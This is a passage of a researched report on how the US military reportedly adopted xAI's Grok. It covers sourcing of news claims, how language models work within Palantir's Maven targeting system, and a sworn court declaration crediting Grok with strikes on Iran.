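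Other outlets turned this into a claim about how agencies were using Grok. The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster* cited the Journal as reporting that agencies were using it "less and less", except to play a "bad guy" in war games. Particle.news wrote that several agencies were keeping it "mainly" for that purpose. In its passage on war games, the Journal reported that officials thought Grok was good at playing a bad guy, and gave war gaming as an example of where that would help. The passage doesn't support either outlet's claim, and it doesn't give the number of games, the agencies that ran them or their share of Grok's use.

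The finding is believable, though, because a human player usually wants an opponent who will bluff, threaten civilians or break a ceasefire if the real enemy would, and a model with strong safeguards may refuse or play the part too politely. The same loose safeguards that worried the agencies' security reviewers could make Grok a better opponent. But Grok could imitate a hostile commander well without accurately predicting what that commander would do, and the Journal's sources did not claim that officials had checked its moves against real events. War games can also use unclassified material, so even regular use in them would not show that Grok was working on a classified network.

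### Onboarded but "not yet being used"

On March 15, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask for a copy of the agreement "reportedly reached" with xAI. In the letter, which is on the U.S. Senate website, she also asked how he planned to integrate Grok into classified systems, whether those would include critical operational systems, and what would keep Grok from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. She also asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual testing. Her source for the agreement was the Axios article, so the letter is not independent confirmation that the agreement existed.

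TechCrunch, a technology news site, reportedly wrote around March 16 that a Pentagon official had described Grok as onboarded but "not yet being used" in a classified setting. No other outlet is known to have obtained the statement independently, so both the wording and the claim depend on that one report and its unnamed source.

If the report is accurate, it is more useful than anything published in February, because the official distinguished between preparing Grok and using it. "Onboarded" is still vague. It might mean that xAI had finished the paperwork, or that engineers had copied Grok's weights onto machines inside a classified network. Officials had already used similar words more loosely. On February 24, one told Albergotti that Grok was "already on board" when discussing which companies had agreed to terms. Three days later, Parnell could have used "onboard" to mean merely that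 xAI was a supplier.

The second half of the statement is clearer. As far as the official knew, nobody was using Grok for classified work three weeks after the agreement, about two weeks after the United States began its strikes on Iran. A command the official had not heard from could still have been running a small trial, and the statement does not cover April or later.

### How far to trust unnamed officials

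The existence of the agreement is the best-supported part of the February reports. The Times and Axios both reported it, an official told Albergotti much the same the next day, and a Pentagon official is well placed to know whether the department has signed a contract. But these may not be separate confirmations, because the official who spoke to Axios could also have been a source for the Times or the person who spoke to Albergotti.

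The officials also had good reason to make Grok sound ready. They hoped that deals with other companies would put pressure on Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's summary of the Times, and news of the xAI agreement came out the day before Hegseth met Amodei. But their admissions that Claude would be hard to replace deserve extra weight, because they weakened the Pentagon's position.

Some claims in these reports can now be checked, with mixed results. On February 23 Axios repeated the Times's report that Google was "close" to a classified deal and OpenAI was "not close". OpenAI signed four days later, and in early March Michael was still trying to bring Google in. The Defense official who spoke to Axios was right to dispute that Google was much closer. Axios also wrote that Grok was already available in the military's unclassified systems. Staff did not get it on GenAI.mil until August,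 though Axios may have meant another system.

Unnamed officials are least reliable as sources on what Grok was doing. Someone who negotiates contracts may not know what is running on JWICS, and someone who does know may be forbidden to discuss it, so officials' silence about a classified use is weak evidence that there was none. The terms of the agreement are easier to disclose. OpenAI published much of its own agreement without revealing any operations.

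## How a language model does intelligence and military work

A language model continues a text one fragment at a time by estimating which fragment is likely to come next. By itself it can't search an archive or watch a drone feed. Other software has to fetch its material and use its answers, so Grok's abilities on a military network depend heavily on what engineers have connected it to. In the Maven Smart System, that software belongs to Palantir. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs [large language models]."

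The Pentagon has published little about what Grok does beyond short lists of purposes. More information is public about Maven's language tools from when they ran on Anthropic's Claude. For details that neither covers, the only guide is how engineers generally build such systems.

### Answering a question from classified reports

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a foreign navy has moved missiles to one of its northern ports since June. From its training data alone, Grok could not draw on anything after its cutoff date, and the data presumably contains no secret reports. Training a version of Grok on the reports would conflict with the need-to-know rule and would also be difficult in practice. James Mazol, a senior official in the Pentagon's research office, said that the department cannot use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data, and that secure computing power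 is one of its biggest challenges (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up reports when someone asks a question. It works in much the same way with Grok, Claude or any other language model.

Preparation starts before anyone asks anything. Software splits each report into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and a small model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the analyst types a question, the software turns that into a vector as well and compares it with each passage, often by this formula:

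similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the vector for the question and p is the vector for a passage. A result near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, which usually means the texts are about similar things. The search can therefore find a passage about "anti-ship weapons" arriving at "the naval base" even if the analyst typed neither phrase. It is worse at matching exact names, such as the number on a ship's hull, so engineers often run a keyword search alongside it.

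The software has to check the analyst's permissions before giving the model any passage. If it only hid the forbidden sources after the model wrote its answer, the answer could still contain secret information from them.

It then gives the model the question, the best remaining passages, and an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite a report for each claim. The model drafts a few paragraphs. The instruction makes the model less likely to invent claims but doesn't prevent it, and the wrong parts of the draft will read as smoothly as the rest. Vincent, reporting Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil, described the output of language models in general as "convincing but not always correct".

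The analyst then has to open the cited reports, because a real report may not support the sentence that cites it. The draft might also present three reports as separate confirmations when they all rest on one intercepted call and so count as one source. The analyst has to consider whether the original source was in a position to know, and whether someone planted the report to mislead (data poisoning).

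None of these steps is publicly documented for Grok. Stanley's declaration lists "intelligence" as one of Grok's missions in Maven, according to Air Force Times, but that word could cover anything from translating a message to drafting an assessment for the president.

Maven's language tools are better described. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on unpublished Palantir documents. A tool called Maven Threads lets users analyze documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio gives them interactive assistants "equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools". Both descriptions are consistent with retrieval, but neither explains how the search works or which intelligence databases it covers.

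The closest thing to a direct link is the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *TM 50H AI ENGINEER ADVANCED* (2026), a training manual that bears the name of the US Army's command for Europe and Africa. It has a chapter on retrieval-augmented generation and refers to Agent Studio. Every page is labeled "draft, unofficial", so the manual is better evidence of what somebody wanted to teach engineers than of what runs on a classified network.

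### An invented example of what a search misses

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst is allowed to read 5,000 reports about the northern port, and 60 of them are relevant to the question about missiles. The search returns 72 reports, 54 of them relevant and 18 not.

| | Matter | Do not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Not retrieved | 6 | 4,922 | 4,928 |
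| Total | 60 | 4,940 | 5,000 |

This search's precision, the share of retrieved reports that are important, is 54 out of 72, or 75%. Its recall, the share of important reports that it retrieved, is 54 out of 60, or 90%.

The analyst can work out the precision by reading all 72 reports, which might take a day, and can throw out the 18 irrelevant ones. But the analyst doesn't know that there were 60 important reports to find, so can't work out the recall. Checking a random sample of the other 4,928 reports wouldn't help much, because a sample of 100 would have only about a 12% chance of including any of the 6 missed ones.

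A recall of 90% would be good enough if the missing reports resembled the others, but the reports a search misses tend to have something in common. Suppose that all 6 came from one well-placed source who calls the port by an old name, and that all 6 describe the missiles leaving again in August. The draft would then state, with 54 accurate citations, that the missiles are still there.

The analyst could ask for more results, which would probably catch some of the missing reports but also bring in many more irrelevant ones. Searching again under the port's other names would bring in fewer irrelevant reports. Before relying on the system, an agency could have people read a few thousand reports in full, mark the ones that matter to a set of test questions, and count how many of those the search finds. No such figures are public for Grok or for any other model in Maven.

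### From sensor detections to a proposed target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The software that grew out of the project, the Maven Smart System, puts information from many sources on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS.

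Image-recognition models detect objects in pictures. Engineers train them on pictures in which people have labeled objects, until the models can mark similar objects in new pictures. The training set for Maven included at least 4 million images of warships and other military objects, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. On a user's screen, a yellow box marks a possible target and a blue box marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone.

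These models are a different kind of AI from Grok. A detector's output is typically a box, a label such as "tank" and a score for how sure it is, and it can't explain what the tank might be doing there. The public version of Grok does accept images, so it could attempt a description of a satellite photograph, but no public account has it detecting objects for Maven. In its own short definition, the CDAO presents Maven as a platform to "analyze and fuse sensor data for real-time object detection" and leaves out language models altogether. (The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November, in a release that Soldier Systems (2026) reprinted.)

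In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user picks a detected object and looks at which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. An algorithm proposes weapons and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same system.

A planned campaign takes longer and involves more people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the process in six steps, following Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

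1. A commander asks for options in a particular situation.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, often thousands of them, and a no-strike list of places such as schools.
3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units that will carry out the strikes.

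Maven can speed up several of these steps, and much of the time it saves comes from people no longer having to move information around. Stanley said in March that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems to get from a detection to a strike, and moved data between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes a similar count of "six, eight, ten" systems that Maven has replaced. Stanley also told a Palantir conference that "the real issue is workflow," as Pirate Wires reported. He said the early detection models could already recognize cars and people but didn't help until the military changed how it made decisions.

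The best-known measure of the gain also has little to do with chatbots. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Neither Claude nor Grok produced that result. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks.

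### Where a language model enters Maven

Palantir's language tools are a layer on top of software that combines data and assesses strike damage, and that software is older than any large language model. According to Defense One, Claude was an add-on that made the system easier to operate and helped coordinate its other parts, but it did not directly recommend targets.

The simplest use of a language model is answering queries. Once a detector has found an object, Maven holds a record that a language model can read, perhaps "possible missile launcher, 81% confidence, 14:20" and a location. An officer could ask for every possible launcher detected within 50 kilometers of a road since Monday and get a summary of the matching records. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described a similar setup, in which an outside AI system supplies the detections and a language agent answers questions about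 them. However, the summary could leave out "possible" and "81%" and list only "three launchers", so the officer wouldn't know that the detections were uncertain.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. He said they also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and work out possible courses of action, which is a larger role than Defense One describes. The two accounts are compatible if the model suggests what to do about an enemy unit while people and other software choose individual targets. In practice, these tasks may be hard to separate, because an officer who reads that one air-defense battery is blocking the plan doesn't need a separate recommendation to strike it.

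In 2023, Palantir demonstrated draft planning with a fictional scenario. An analyst asks the assistant about enemy activity, gets a picture of a tank and requests three courses of action. In such a scene, the model writes the options in plain language and lists what each would need. Ordinary software is safer for calculating fuel and flight time because it gives the same answer every time. CSIS treats Maven's ranking algorithm separately from its language tools.

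Language models also do more routine work in Maven. Before the military shares intelligence with an ally, staff must check whether disclosure rules permit it, a notoriously slow process. Palantir has added a library of these rules that users can search with a language model, and a tool for tracking requests.

An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. No published measurement supports the fivefold figure, and it is unclear which part of targeting it covers. The figure almost certainly concerns Claude or earlier models.

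Less is publicly known about Grok. According to Stanley's declaration, Maven uses it for targeting. Emil Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT and Claude, as Vincent reported. Speed would help with an agent that has to run dozens of searches before it answers. But Michael was relaying users' impressions, gave no figures, and did not compare the models' accuracy. He also said that each model had different attributes "depending on the mission", which suggests that users may send some jobs to Grok and others to ChatGPT, though he did not say which jobs.

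### Where people review and approve

According to CSIS, people check the labels that the detectors produce and give the order to strike. Defense One wrote that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. That describes the process around Maven, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows some weapons to select targets themselves. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* (2026) noted that the June court filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

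The value of a person's approval depends on what that person has time to check. *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defense publication Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026. She reported that parts of the software can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system completes the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on through a phone or tablet. A person is still in the chain, but one tap may have to replace several of the checks in the six-step process.

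The clearest public case of these checks failing is the Tomahawk missile strike that killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the school became a target. Defense One argued that Maven had let targeting move faster than people could verify the data. CSIS was more favorable, saying Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor".

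Minab is strong evidence that an old database entry can pass every human check, but weaker evidence that speed was the cause, since a slower staff could have trusted the same entry. But CSIS cites no error rates for its view either, and the exercise it relies on compared performance and staff numbers.

There is no public evidence that a language model contributed to the mistake, and the model that officials acknowledged using in Maven at the time was Claude, not Grok. A language model with search could still make this kind of error harder to notice. If an analyst asked about the building, the model would find the outdated entry and cite it accurately, so checking the citation would not reveal the error. To catch it, the analyst would need a recent photograph of the building and a reason to look at it.

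### Planning and logistics

Stanley's declaration lists several functions for Grok, including drafting reports, forecasting supply needs and testing plans against an adversary's likely moves. The list is official, but how Grok does each job is not public, so this section describes how language models in general do such work.

**Report drafting** is the task best suited to a language model. A staff officer supplies notes, earlier reports and the required format, and the model produces a draft for the officer to correct. The same method would work for reporting on readiness (whether units have the people, equipment and training to fight), which is another of Grok's purposes in Maven. The model could condense forty units' weekly reports into two pages. The danger is that it could leave out something important, such as the one line about a shortage of spare engines.

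Supply forecasts depend on arithmetic. In an invented example, a unit has 12,000 shells, fires 400 a day and waits 21 days for a delivery. The stock lasts 30 days, so the unit must order within 9 days. If the firing rate rises to 600 a day, the stock lasts 20 days, and an order placed today arrives a day late. A language model can make mistakes in these calculations, particularly across thousands of items. It is better for the model to pull the figures from a database, run a forecasting program on them and explain the result. It can also help a planner examine what would happen if a port closed or the fighting doubled.

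The forecast's accuracy depends on the records behind it, and by Stanley's own account those are poor. In September, three months after his declaration, he said the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chain and logistics data all the way back to procurement, Harper reported. Grok may well forecast the supply of items whose records are complete, but it can't compensate for missing data, such as a supplier's stock level that nobody has sent to the Pentagon.

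Logistics is also one of the few jobs that officials have named for Grok for Government. The Department of War's August release gave supply-chain management and market research for equipment buyers as examples. Market research might mean asking which companies make a type of generator and comparing their published specifications. The product also has reusable "playbooks", so an office that finds a good way to compare suppliers can save it for the next person.

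These everyday jobs may account for most of what Grok does. A person familiar with OpenAI's military work said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and involves routine documents in areas like personnel, logistics and contracts (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The person was promoting ChatGPT, but the description applies equally to Grok.

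In September, the software around the unclassified version of Grok still limited what users could do. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software use a model, and couldn't work inside an email inbox. If so, a logistician would have to upload a spreadsheet by hand instead of having Grok check the live inventory. The same official couldn't build agents there, although in July a Pentagon team had been teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them. Access may have varied between offices.

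To **test a plan**, staff can give a language model the plan and material on how the enemy fights, then have it respond as the enemy commander. An officer or a second copy of the model answers, and a referee or a simulation program works out the result of each move. Staff can repeat the game with different starting conditions. By February, officials had reportedly found Grok effective in similar war gaming.

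Simulating a plan against an enemy played by a language model can reveal weaknesses that the planners hadn't thought of, such as a supply route that depends on one bridge. The success rate is much less useful, because the same model plays every opponent and they are likely to share its habits. A plan that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs therefore doesn't have a 90% chance of success against a real enemy. The CDAO has an AI-enabled simulation project called Ender's Foundry but has not publicly linked Grok to it.

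### Weapons development

Engineering a weapon involves a lot of text, and a language model can help with it at several stages. Early on, engineers write requirements, which are precise statements of what the weapon must do. For example, one document might require a surveillance drone to fly for 40 minutes in the cold, while another limits the weight of its battery. A model could search hundreds of pages and flag these two requirements to an engineer as a possible conflict. The engineer would still have to calculate whether a battery within that limit can last 40 minutes.

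Software development is the most developed use. Language models can write code, explain old code that nobody on the team remembers, and write tests. Passing those tests does not prove that the code is safe, especially if the same model wrote both. For example, a wrong assumption about what a drone should do when it loses its radio link would end up in both the code and the tests.

After a trial flight, a model can write a program to search the sensor logs for events such as jumps in motor temperature, compare the results with the requirements, and draft the test report. The flight is still necessary because a model can't determine how a new part behaves in the air without measurements.

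Almost nothing is public about Grok in this role. The CDAO does not name a model for Open Arsenal, its project for turning intelligence into weapons. When Michael compared the companies' strengths in March, he mentioned Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding and xAI for "real-time content". CSIS thought engineers might be using Anthropic's coding tool on Maven's own software, but found no public statement confirming it.

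Engineers may be using Grok even though there is no public evidence of it. A programmer with access to GenAI.mil could ask Grok for help with unclassified code for a weapon without the public hearing of it.

### From a possible use to an actual one

Descriptions of these systems help in judging which claims about Grok are plausible. Maven has a tool for answering questions about uploaded documents, so a model connected to that tool could summarize a captured manual. A claim that Grok spotted a particular tank in drone video would need strong evidence, because separate models do that job.

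Descriptions of the Maven tools are of little use for establishing what Grok did, because Palantir advertises its software as working with many models. The same description of Maven Threads fits Grok, ChatGPT and Claude. CSIS knew the tools in detail but, apparently writing before Stanley's declaration, still found it unclear which companies' models, if any, would join Claude in Maven. The declaration has since established that a version of Grok is in Maven, but it did not establish which tools Grok runs.

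Maven's user numbers don't show how many people use a language model either. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol, but some of them may look only at the map.

Official descriptions can also make a tool sound more specialized than it is. On December 8, 2025, Michael promised new AI tools for logistics, intelligence analysis and combat planning in "days or weeks", according to Nextgov's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says* (2025). The next day the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a general chatbot for unclassified work. If he meant GenAI.mil, the three functions were topics staff might choose to ask a chatbot about.

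A record would show actual use only if it identified the model that answered, what someone asked it, and what that person did with the answer. Stanley gave a sworn account of Grok's value in combat, but Air Force Times noted that he did not elaborate on how operators had used it.

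## Sworn testimony about Grok and the strikes on Iran

### The lawsuit over the gas turbines

Stanley's account of Grok in combat comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. xAI runs Grok in data centers around the border between Tennessee and Mississippi, and powers them partly with gas turbines on trailers in Southaven, Mississippi. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the citizen suit provision of the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups sue alleged polluters. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the complaint said that there were at least 27 turbines and that they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

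Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that it needed no permits because the turbines were mobile and temporary. The NAACP disagreed and in May asked Judge Debra Brown to stop xAI from running them without permits during the case. By June xAI had 57 turbines at the site and expected to finish a permanent power plant early in 2027, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*.

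On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP), said the federal government had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. The government attached a letter from Mississippi's governor about the state's economy and a sworn declaration in which Stanley explained why the military needs Grok.

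Switching off the turbines in Southaven would not shut down Grok in Maven, because a model on a classified network runs on separate machines. Stanley's argument was mostly about later versions of Grok. He wrote that if xAI lost the power plant, it would have less capacity to train and improve its models, and the military's version would fall behind.

### What Stanley swore to

The declaration is four pages long, and the Justice Department posted it only as scanned images. The government's brief quotes several paragraphs by number, and some news outlets printed whole sentences from it. These quotations mostly match where they overlap, but the brief's wording changes the meaning in two places.

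One of these is in paragraph 4, from which the Department of Justice took its counts of four models for national security work and three for the classified networks. The Debrief (2026), a science and technology news site, quotes the original at greater length. In it, Stanley called xAI one of three "enterprise providers" equipped to sustain critical operations on the Secret and Top Secret networks, "due to the enormous resources required for initial certification". He was counting companies, and the reason he gave was the resources needed for approval, not how well each company's model performs.

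That sentence is also the closest the public record comes to confirming that the Pentagon has approved Grok for Top Secret work. A company that "remains" one of three certified providers has presumably been certified. But the quoted text doesn't include the name of an authorization, its date or the service it covers.

The counts don't support the argument that Grok is irreplaceable, because by those counts two other companies can do the same classified work. The government's lawyers make a better argument elsewhere in the brief, where they quote a June 5 presidential memorandum that warns against "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Losing xAI would leave the Pentagon with two suppliers instead of three, which is a real disadvantage even if both are good.

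Stanley introduced the Grok Gov Model in paragraph 5 and said it has features that no other leading model has. None of these features appears in the published quotations, so nobody outside the government can check the claim.

He also listed the missions that the model supports inside Maven as "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", so not all of them are combat missions. Because the statement is in the present tense and describes a system that Stanley's own office manages, it is much better evidence that Grok was running in Maven by June 15 than anything that came before it.

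According to Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, Stanley wrote that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Top Secret network. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Stanley equated the daily total to 1.5 billion words, or up to six million pages.

A month earlier, Stanley had told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven had over 50,000 users. If all of them were on the Top Secret network, two billion tokens would come to 40,000 per person, or about 120 pages a day. Hardly anyone types or reads that much in a chat window, so most of the text is probably reports that software fetched and passed to a model. The total is good evidence that the military uses language models heavily on a Top Secret network. But it covers every model in Maven, and Stanley is not known to have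 given Grok's share.

The witness made the claim about the strikes in paragraph 6 of his testimony. In paragraph 8 he called Grok's continued availability "a matter of paramount national security", and in paragraph 10 he warned that limits on energy or computing power could affect "many tools" that military and civilian staff use.

### Who or what "enabled" the strikes

Stanley wrote, as quoted by The Debrief, that "MSS [Maven Smart System] frontier workflows" had "enabled" US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, which the US government calls Operation Epic Fury. He presented this as a sign of the greater efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

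The government's lawyers quoted most of that sentence in their brief but changed its subject to Grok, which they said enabled the strikes "through the Department's Maven Smart Systems". News outlets then split between the two versions. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story published by Arab News, has Maven as the subject, while Common Dreams has the Grok model. eWeek named Grok in its headline and Maven in its text.

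| Account | What "enabled" the strikes |
|---|---|
| Stanley's declaration, as quoted by The Debrief | "MSS frontier workflows" |
| Department of Justice brief | Grok, through Maven |
| Arab News | Maven |
| Common Dreams | The Grok model used within Maven |
| eWeek, headline | Grok, which "helped direct" the strikes |
| eWeek, text | Maven |

What the sentence proves depends heavily on its subject. A workflow in Maven can include image detectors, a map, an algorithm that matches weapons to targets, and the people who approve each step. "Frontier" usually refers to the most advanced general-purpose AI models, so a "frontier workflow" probably also uses a large language model. Several companies make such models. If the workflows enabled the strikes, Grok might have worked on all 2,000 targets, summarized background reports for a few dozen, or done nothing during those four days.

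Stanley did connect Grok to the strikes. He introduced the figure "to further illustrate the uses of the Grok Gov Model" and, in the same sentence, credited the model with the gain in efficiency. A reader could fairly infer that Grok was involved, but the brief removed the uncertainty about how much.

Stanley offered the strikes as an example of the model's uses. The lawyers' brief also changed that context by putting the strikes directly after the claim about features "found in no other frontier AI model", with the words "for example", as if they demonstrated such a feature. A count of targets can't demonstrate one, because it can't be used to tell which software did what.

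Some reporters went much further than either document. The Debrief's article, which has the fullest quotation, also said that Grok had "fired" thousands of missiles. By October, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) was reporting as fact that Grok had helped launch missiles. The published parts of Stanley's declaration do not describe Grok launching or controlling a weapon.

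"Enabled" is also vague, because it leaves open how many targets US forces would have hit without the software. CSIS gives a comparison for Maven as a whole, saying the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before Maven existed. To credit Grok with greater efficiency, Stanley would have needed to compare Maven with Grok to Maven with another language model or none. No such figures are public.

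### The pace of the strikes

The arithmetic is simple:

2,000 targets ÷ 96 hours ≈ 21 targets an hour

(96 × 60) minutes ÷ 2,000 targets ≈ 2.9 minutes per target

The time spent reviewing each target could have been much longer than the second figure, because many teams work at once and staff choose and review many targets before a planned campaign begins. In an invented example where each target needed two hours of one person's attention, the 2,000 targets would need 4,000 hours of work. About 42 people on duty at all times could do that within the 96 hours, which a large headquarters could manage. The average therefore doesn't show that anyone rushed or that the checks were good. Judging either would require knowing how many people reviewed the targets and what they looked at.

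Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett wrote, in an analysis for the Lieber Institute at West Point that The Debrief quoted, that US Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour, about 48 times the rate in Stanley's declaration. The two numbers can both be right, because generating a target means proposing it, and most proposals need not lead to a strike. If both are right, the software proposed far more targets than the military attacked, and a great deal depended on how people chose among them.

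Stanley gave Congress a third figure in May. He credited Maven and the War Data Platform, which supplies military data to other systems, with helping US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in "just weeks". At the declaration's pace of 2,000 targets every four days, 13,000 would take 26 days. That pace is therefore not extreme and could have occurred more than once, so the number alone isn't enough to identify which four days Stanley meant.

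### The problem with the dates

Terrill took the 96 hours to be the first four days of the war, which is probably right, although it isn't stated in the quoted sentence. People usually count hours from the start of a war. The total also fits, since more than 1,000 targets on the first day would leave about 1,000 for the next three. That slowdown is believable because US forces would already have struck the targets they prepared in advance.

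If Terrill is right, Grok had very little time to get ready:

- **February 23:** The New York Times and Axios report that xAI has signed an agreement for classified systems.
- **End of February:** The strikes on Iran begin.
- **March:** The US government acknowledges that it is still using Claude in the war, according to Arab News.
- **About March 16:** A Pentagon official reportedly describes Grok as "not yet being used" in a classified setting.
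- **May 14:** Stanley credits Maven with the strikes in his statement to Congress and doesn't name Grok.
- **June 15:** Stanley signs the declaration that credits Grok.

Stanley didn't name Grok in his May statement, but he didn't name Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini either. He was explaining his office's programs to the people who oversee them, not comparing suppliers, so the omission is weaker evidence against Grok than it looks. The statement does show that he could describe the same campaign at length without treating Grok as essential to it.

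The March official and Stanley would both be right if Stanley meant a later set of 96 hours. Grok could have entered classified use in the second half of March and worked on strikes after that. Palantir advertises Maven as working with many models, so adding one partway through a war is plausible. But Stanley would have had to pick four days from the middle of the campaign without giving their dates.

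The March official may also have been wrong or poorly informed. A small team could have been running Grok in Maven on the Top Secret network without someone who dealt with contracts knowing, and xAI had claimed a partnership for classified work as early as December. But the strikes began within a week of the reported agreement. It would be hard in that time to copy a model onto a closed network, get it approved and train people to use it, and Stanley himself wrote of the "enormous resources" that certification takes.

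That leaves the possibility that Claude did all or most of the language work during the opening strikes. Stanley may have used Maven's record in the war to illustrate a kind of work that Grok does now. His sentence allows this reading because its subject is "MSS frontier workflows" and Claude was the frontier model that officials acknowledged using. But efficiency that Claude provided in March was not "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", so on this reading the sentence is misleading even if he did not mean to claim that Grok was used in the strikes.

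If the 96 hours were the opening four days, this last explanation is the most likely. It fits what the March official said, the government's acknowledgment about Claude, and the difficulty of installing a model so quickly. It requires only that a document lawyers wanted for a particular purpose was loosely worded. The Pentagon is not known to have clarified the dates or said which model ran in those workflows. A Maven log entry showing the time and the model's name could settle the question.

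### The school in Minab

Crediting Grok with the strikes of the opening days also raises the question of its part in the mistakes. The worst known mistake, the strike on the girls' school in Minab, apparently resulted from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency record whose error predates Grok by years.

No public evidence connects the school to Grok. The published parts of Stanley's declaration don't identify any of the 2,000 targets. If the school was among them, it passed through Maven, but people and other software could have selected it there without a language model reading its entry. Showing a connection would require records of what a model retrieved or wrote about the building and what the officers who approved the strike did with that information.

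Dorsey and Moffett cited figures of as many as 1,700 civilian deaths by May 2026 and argued that the number "calls that narrative into serious question", referring to the claim that AI makes war more precise. This is a fair challenge to officials who advertise precision. But the wider toll includes deaths from bad intelligence, deliberate choices to accept civilian casualties, and weapons that missed, so it can't show how many deaths AI caused or prevented.

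### How far to trust the declaration

Stanley made his statement under oath, so he could be prosecuted for a deliberate lie. He also runs the office responsible for Maven and can find out which models it uses. His oath and position add the most weight to his plain statements about the present, such as that Grok is deployed in Maven and supports targeting. Colleagues could easily contradict these statements if they were false. The statements are strong evidence that Grok was installed and good evidence that people were using it for real work by June.

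The oath adds less credibility to the sentence about the strikes, because "illustrate", "enabled" and "made possible" are loose enough that Stanley could defend them whether Grok did a lot or a little. He was also writing to help the government end a lawsuit against one of his office's suppliers, so he had an incentive to choose an impressive example and leave out its limits.

No one is known to have questioned him about it, and the government's legal argument gave the court little reason to. The government's lawyers wrote that their reasons for seeking dismissal "do not dictate" whether the judge should dismiss the case, and that courts are unsuited to reviewing such reasons. Under that argument, the government would have been entitled to dismissal even if the military had never used Grok. The Harvard program called the national security concerns in the filing "indefinite".

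xAI repeated the claim in stronger terms in the fall. In a brief to the federal appeals court on October 12, it told the judges that US forces rely on Grok "for targeting operations" in a conflict that was still going on, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). This is not a second witness. The brief cites declarations from the lower court for the point and doesn't name the conflict. xAI also had a great deal at stake, since it predicted "billions of dollars in financial losses" if the court shut off the turbines.

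Other parts of the same brief weaken the case for an emergency. xAI described the turbines as "truly temporary" and told the court it had already removed nearly a dozen while it moved to permanent power. An order against the remaining turbines might therefore slow the training of new models for some months, a smaller harm than the long-term damage Stanley warned of. xAI also disclosed that the Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If so, a loss of power there could affect the military's other suppliers, and the government could have made much of its argument without determining which model had helped with the strikes.

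### The court's rulings

On October 19, Judge Brown let the federal government join the case but refused its request to dismiss the NAACP's suit. Lin quotes her as writing that the Environmental Protection Agency's leading role in enforcing the Clean Air Act does not give the federal government "complete control" over all lawsuits under the act. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to act.

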